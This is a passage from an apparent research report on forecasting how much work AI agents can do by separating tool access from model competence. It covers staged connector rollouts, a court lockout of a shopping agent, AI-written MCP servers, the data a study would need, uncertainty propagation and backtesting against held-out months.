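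Testing models with tools from different years requires someone to save the old tools. Kraishan found that MCP servers often change between versions, so a test in 2027 that connects to today's servers by name may get different tools. Developers also retire old models, although anyone can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights. Even with good copies, an old model may do badly with new tools only because the tools' instructions suit newer models.

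Reruns measure how much tools add to what an agent can do, but deployment data is needed to find out how many agents have those tools and what happens when a real office gets them.

### Connectors released to some users before others

Suppose a company gives a new connector to some firms before others, but gives every firm each new model at the same time. Agents at the firms with the connector go from completing 30% of a fixed set of tasks to 45%, while agents at the other firms go from 30% to 36%. The six-point rise at the firms without the connector is the effect of the better model alone. The other nine points are the effect of the connector, provided the two groups would otherwise have improved equally.

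That condition is most believable if the company chooses the early firms at random. The analysis should then compare firms that could use the connector with firms that couldn't, regardless of who turned it on, because the firms that turn it on are not a random group. If only 40% of the early firms turned it on, and the offer had no other effect, the connector added 22.5 points for those that did.

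Companies already hold data close to what is needed. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses weekly records for organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, between January 2024 and March 2026. The staggered adoption dates are similar to the design above, but each organisation chose its own date. Among US public companies, adopters were larger and spent more on research than non-adopters. The records cover messages, active users and the amount of text generated, but not whether tasks succeeded. They also leave out personal accounts and software that uses OpenAI's models through its API.

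A study should follow a fixed group of firms, because growth in total output includes output from new customers. In the same data, total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, but only about fourfold among organisations that had adopted by the start of that period. Using the total to estimate a typical customer's growth would give a doubling time of 3.2 months, whereas output from existing customers as a group doubled every 4.5 months.

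OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares customers that have the same models available. In a typical firm, 9% of active users each week use plugins, which combine instructions for a workflow with connections to company data and tools. The figure is 21% at "frontier firms", the top 10% of customers by output per user, and 95% at OpenAI itself. Model availability alone therefore cannot explain the variation in use. But OpenAI defines frontier firms by how heavily they use AI, so the comparison cannot show whether plugins cause heavy use or heavy users try more plugins. OpenAI also re-ranks firms every month, so the frontier group in June may contain different firms than in January.

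A product launch gives a more precise date but can change several things at once. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models from different companies. It counts responses that end with a tool call as agentic. These responses made up between 8.2% and 8.7% of all tokens from June to September 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September, and the share then rose every month, reaching 76.8% a year later. A better scaffold may have started the rise, but Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same day.

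Borri and colleagues compare firms more carefully. They estimated each public company's exposure to agents before the launch, based on how its share price moved with agent use, and kept that estimate fixed. They found no significant difference in the growth of job advertisements between more and less exposed companies before the launch, and slower growth at the more exposed ones afterwards. Job advertisements do not measure what agents can do, but a forecaster could use the same design by listing the systems each firm could connect to agents before a launch, then tracking the tasks agents complete.

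### Services that withdraw access

Models' competence and their access to tools usually rise together, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of each. When a service blocks agents, access falls while the model stays the same, so these cases are especially informative about the effect of access.

In March 2026 a US court temporarily barred the AI search company Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon. An appeals court overturned that ruling by early August, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). In September the appeals court left in place its decision letting the agent shop there for users, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Because a court can suspend an order during an appeal, a study could not rely on the dates of the rulings alone. It would need Perplexity's or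 Amazon's records of when the agent could actually use the site.

With those records, the researcher could compare purchases on Amazon with purchases at other shops before, during and after a lockout. Suppose the agent normally completes 60% of requests to buy something on Amazon. If that rate falls to zero during the lockout, the site was essential to the task. If it falls only to 35% because the agent finds the same goods elsewhere, other shops can partly replace Amazon, and the simple product would overstate the loss.

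Users may stop asking for purchases once they hear of a ban, so the researcher should measure the number of requests as well as the share that succeed. Services are also more likely to ban popular agents, so bans aren't random. Technical outages are closer to random, but they usually last only hours, which is too short for firms to change how they work.

### Feedback from models to tools

Competence and access also rise together because models help build tools. Stein found signs of AI help in 6% of the MCP servers created in January 2025 and in 62% of those created in February 2026. These signs, taken from the first month of each project's GitHub history, included lines naming an AI co-author, settings files for coding agents and changes submitted by AI accounts.

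This method misses AI help that leaves no label, so the true shares are probably higher. Part of the increase may come from programmers switching to assistants that label their work. Claude Code accounted for 69% of the servers with signs of AI help. A settings file shows that a programmer used an assistant, but not how much of the server the assistant wrote.

The effect on the number of tools is harder to estimate. If programmers would have written all of these servers anyway, AI added none. If none of them would have existed without AI, AI multiplied the number of new servers in February 2026 by 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The upper estimate would be higher if Stein's method missed many servers.

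A simple equation includes this feedback:

monthly growth of a = (g + k·p) × (1 − a/c)

Here g is the growth without help from models, k is the extra growth from fully competent models, and c is the ceiling on access. The last factor slows growth as access approaches the ceiling.

In the earlier projection, p for eight-hour tasks rises from 60% to 85% in a year. If access starts at 20% with a ceiling of 80%, and none of its initial growth comes from models (g = 6%, k = 0), it reaches 33% after a year. If half of the initial growth comes from models (g = 3%, k = 5%), access reaches 34%. If all of the initial growth comes from models (g = 0, k = 10%), access reaches 36%.

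The feedback makes little difference over a year in this example because p cannot rise much further. It could matter more if models write integrations many times faster, a speedup that a success rate does not capture. But models that write code mainly help build working tools. They do much less to help get a finance manager to approve a payment connection, so k may be small wherever consent is the main obstacle.

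Because of feedback, the estimated effect of a better model can also include the tools that the model helps people build. A rerun with fixed tools leaves them out, while a comparison of firms over several years includes them. Adding a separate allowance for AI-written tools to the estimate from firms would therefore count them twice.

### The ideal dataset

The ideal dataset would have a row for each task in a random sample of a firm's work, including tasks that nobody gave to an agent. The row for paying an invoice would record whether the firm had connected the payment system, whether the login worked that day and whether the agent had permission to pay that amount. It would also record whether the agent called the payment tool, whether the supplier got the right sum and whether the bookkeeper had to help. It would include the date and the exact versions of the model and scaffold.

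Access, *a*, is the share of rows in which every necessary tool was present, working and permitted. The share of those tasks that the agent completed gives its competence, *p*, only if staff did not choose which ones it attempted. To avoid this, the firm could have the agent attempt a random sample of accessible tasks in a copy of its systems, where no real money moves. If the agent failed because it never called a payment tool that was working and permitted, the failure would count against *p*.

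Nobody publishes such a dataset. The closest public figure on whether tools are present comes from OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), which reports that roughly one in four enterprises had not turned on connectors to company data. A company that had connected one calendar would count the same as one that had connected every system it owns, so this does not mean that access was 75%. The share of users at a typical firm who use plugins each week is much lower, at 9%, partly because it counts people instead of companies and measures use instead of availability.

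Permissions are the hardest part to observe from outside. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI companies track lists of the permissions they give AI systems, and consider this one of the most feasible ways to start monitoring oversight. For several other sensitive measures, they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals. Banks or hospitals could report their permission lists through a similar system. To be useful for forecasting, each list would need to include dates and separate permission to read from permission to make changes.

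OpenRouter's records are the best source on tool calls across different companies' models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) describe in *State of AI* what OpenRouter logs for each request, including the time, the model, the number of tokens and whether the request used tool calling. They had no access to the text of the requests, so they could not see whether an agent had finished its task. Prices and the available models affect who uses the service and for what.

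The share of tokens overstates how common tool calls are, because agents read and write more than other users of models. In a sample that Borri and colleagues describe, requests for agent tasks and coding used about 54,000 tokens on average, compared with about 9,500 for other requests. If responses that call tools are longer by the same ratio, 76.8% of tokens would correspond to about 37% of requests. The share can also change for reasons unrelated to access. It fell from 15.4% in May 2025 to 8.5% in June, and agents are unlikely to have lost access to nearly half of their tools in a month.

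| What to record | Nearest existing source | Who holds it | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work categories for 8.7 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages (Chatterji and colleagues) | OpenAI | Omits work that nobody brought to ChatGPT |
| Tool present | Share of enterprises with connectors turned on (OpenAI) | OpenAI | One connector counts the same as many |
| Tool working | Start-up test of 400 public MCP servers (Afsar) | Public | Random public servers, tried without credentials |
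| Permission granted | Claude Code's stops to ask for credentials or access, 12% of its stops (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Mostly software work; omits tasks nobody tried |
| Call made | Tool-call share of tokens, 76.8% in September 2026 (Borri and colleagues) | OpenRouter | About 2% of world use; long tasks count for more |
| Task completed | Claude's judgment of whether conversations succeeded (Appel and colleagues) | Anthropic | Users choose the tasks, and a model does the grading |
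| Human help | Interventions per Claude Code session (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Figures come from Anthropic's own staff |
| Date and model version | Log of each request (Aubakirova and colleagues) | OpenRouter | Does not identify the scaffold or the whole task |

These sources cannot be joined directly because they cover different users, products and months. Multiplying the share of enterprises with connectors (75%) by the share of public servers that started (49%) would not estimate anyone's access. Even one company's data may lack the necessary links, as Anthropic's API data does.

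A modest new survey would probably be more useful than a larger collection of existing logs. With 1,000 independent tasks, the standard error on an access rate of 40% would be about 1.5 percentage points. But tasks at the same firm are not independent, because one manager may approve or refuse many connections. If the correlation between tasks at the same firm is 0.2, a survey of 50 tasks at each of 20 firms would have a standard error of about 5 points. Surveying two tasks at each of 500 firms, also 1,000 tasks, would reduce it to about 1.7 points. The survey should therefore cover many firms, and it should return to the same ones every few months.

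### Carrying uncertainty through the forecast

A single best guess for each input hides how little the data settle. It is better to run the forecast thousands of times with different plausible values:

1. Draw a starting time horizon, a slope and a doubling time, and calculate *p* for each group of tasks.
2. Draw values for the growth of access, its ceiling and the feedback from models, and calculate *a* for each group, using the *p* from the same run.
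3. Choose a rule for combining the two, such as the product or one that lets competence make up for missing tools.
4. Add up the results across the groups, then report the middle value and the range.

The third step matters because the data may not show which rule is right. In the example at the start of this section, the three sets of weights gave 20%, 28% and 40% for the second year. A forecaster with no reason to prefer one should report all three, since a narrow interval around 28% would reflect only the choice of weights.

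Suppose that next year's *p* has a 95% range of 65% to 90%, which roughly covers the errors in the starting horizon and doubling time discussed earlier, and that *a* has a range of 20% to 80%. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, D has a range of 15% to 62%. Access accounts for about 95% of the variance, so data on access would help most, and even perfect knowledge of *p* would hardly narrow the forecast.

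The two errors are probably correlated. If models improve faster than expected, people may also write more integrations and trust agents with more permissions. A correlation of 0.5 would widen the range for D to 14–67%. Using the same *p* in both calculations, as in the second step, accounts for the part of the correlation that comes from AI-written tools, but the effect of growing trust needs a separate term.

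### Testing on held-out months

To test the method, a forecaster can hide the most recent months, fit the model to the earlier ones and compare its forecasts with what happened. The comparison needs a model-only baseline that uses the same forecast of competence but keeps access at its last observed value:

baseline forecast = last observed a × forecast p

joint forecast = forecast a × forecast p

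In the earlier projection, six months of progress would raise *p* from 60% to 74%. With access fixed at 20%, the baseline forecast for D is 15%. If the joint model instead projects access of 28%, its forecast is 21%. The joint model would be closer if the true value were 19%, and the baseline would be closer if it were 16%. Because the two forecasts differ only in how they treat access, comparing their errors shows whether forecasting access improved the result.

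A third forecast should extend the past growth of D without using *a* or *p*. If it is as accurate as the joint model, the extra data have not yet been worth collecting, though they may still help when one of the trends changes.

OpenRouter's monthly figures show how hard it can be to forecast from earlier data, although they measure tool calls and not deployed capability. A forecaster who extended the flat tool-call share of June to September 2025 would have predicted about 8% or 9% for September 2026. One who waited until March 2026 and extended the rise in log-odds since October would have predicted about 93%. The actual share was 77%. A useful joint model would have to be more accurate than both forecasts, using only what was known at the time.

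A fair test needs saved copies of the data as they stood at each forecast date, because it is easy to include later information by accident. For example, METR has since revised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, and Stein reconstructed the early tool counts from later records. The set of tasks also has to stay the same throughout.

Monthly forecasts with overlapping periods provide fewer separate tests than their number suggests. Twelve monthly forecasts, each looking six months ahead, cover only 17 months, which is less than three separate six-month periods. Testing across firms adds information, especially if some firms' access jumped while others' stayed flat. The joint model should beat the baseline for firms whose access jumped and roughly match it for the others. If it beats the baseline for both groups, the improvement probably comes from something other than access, such as a more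 flexible curve.

The forecaster should score *a*, *p* and D separately. A model that predicts 50% access and 60% competence gets D exactly right if the true values are 40% and 75%, but both of its trends are wrong, and the errors may not cancel next time.
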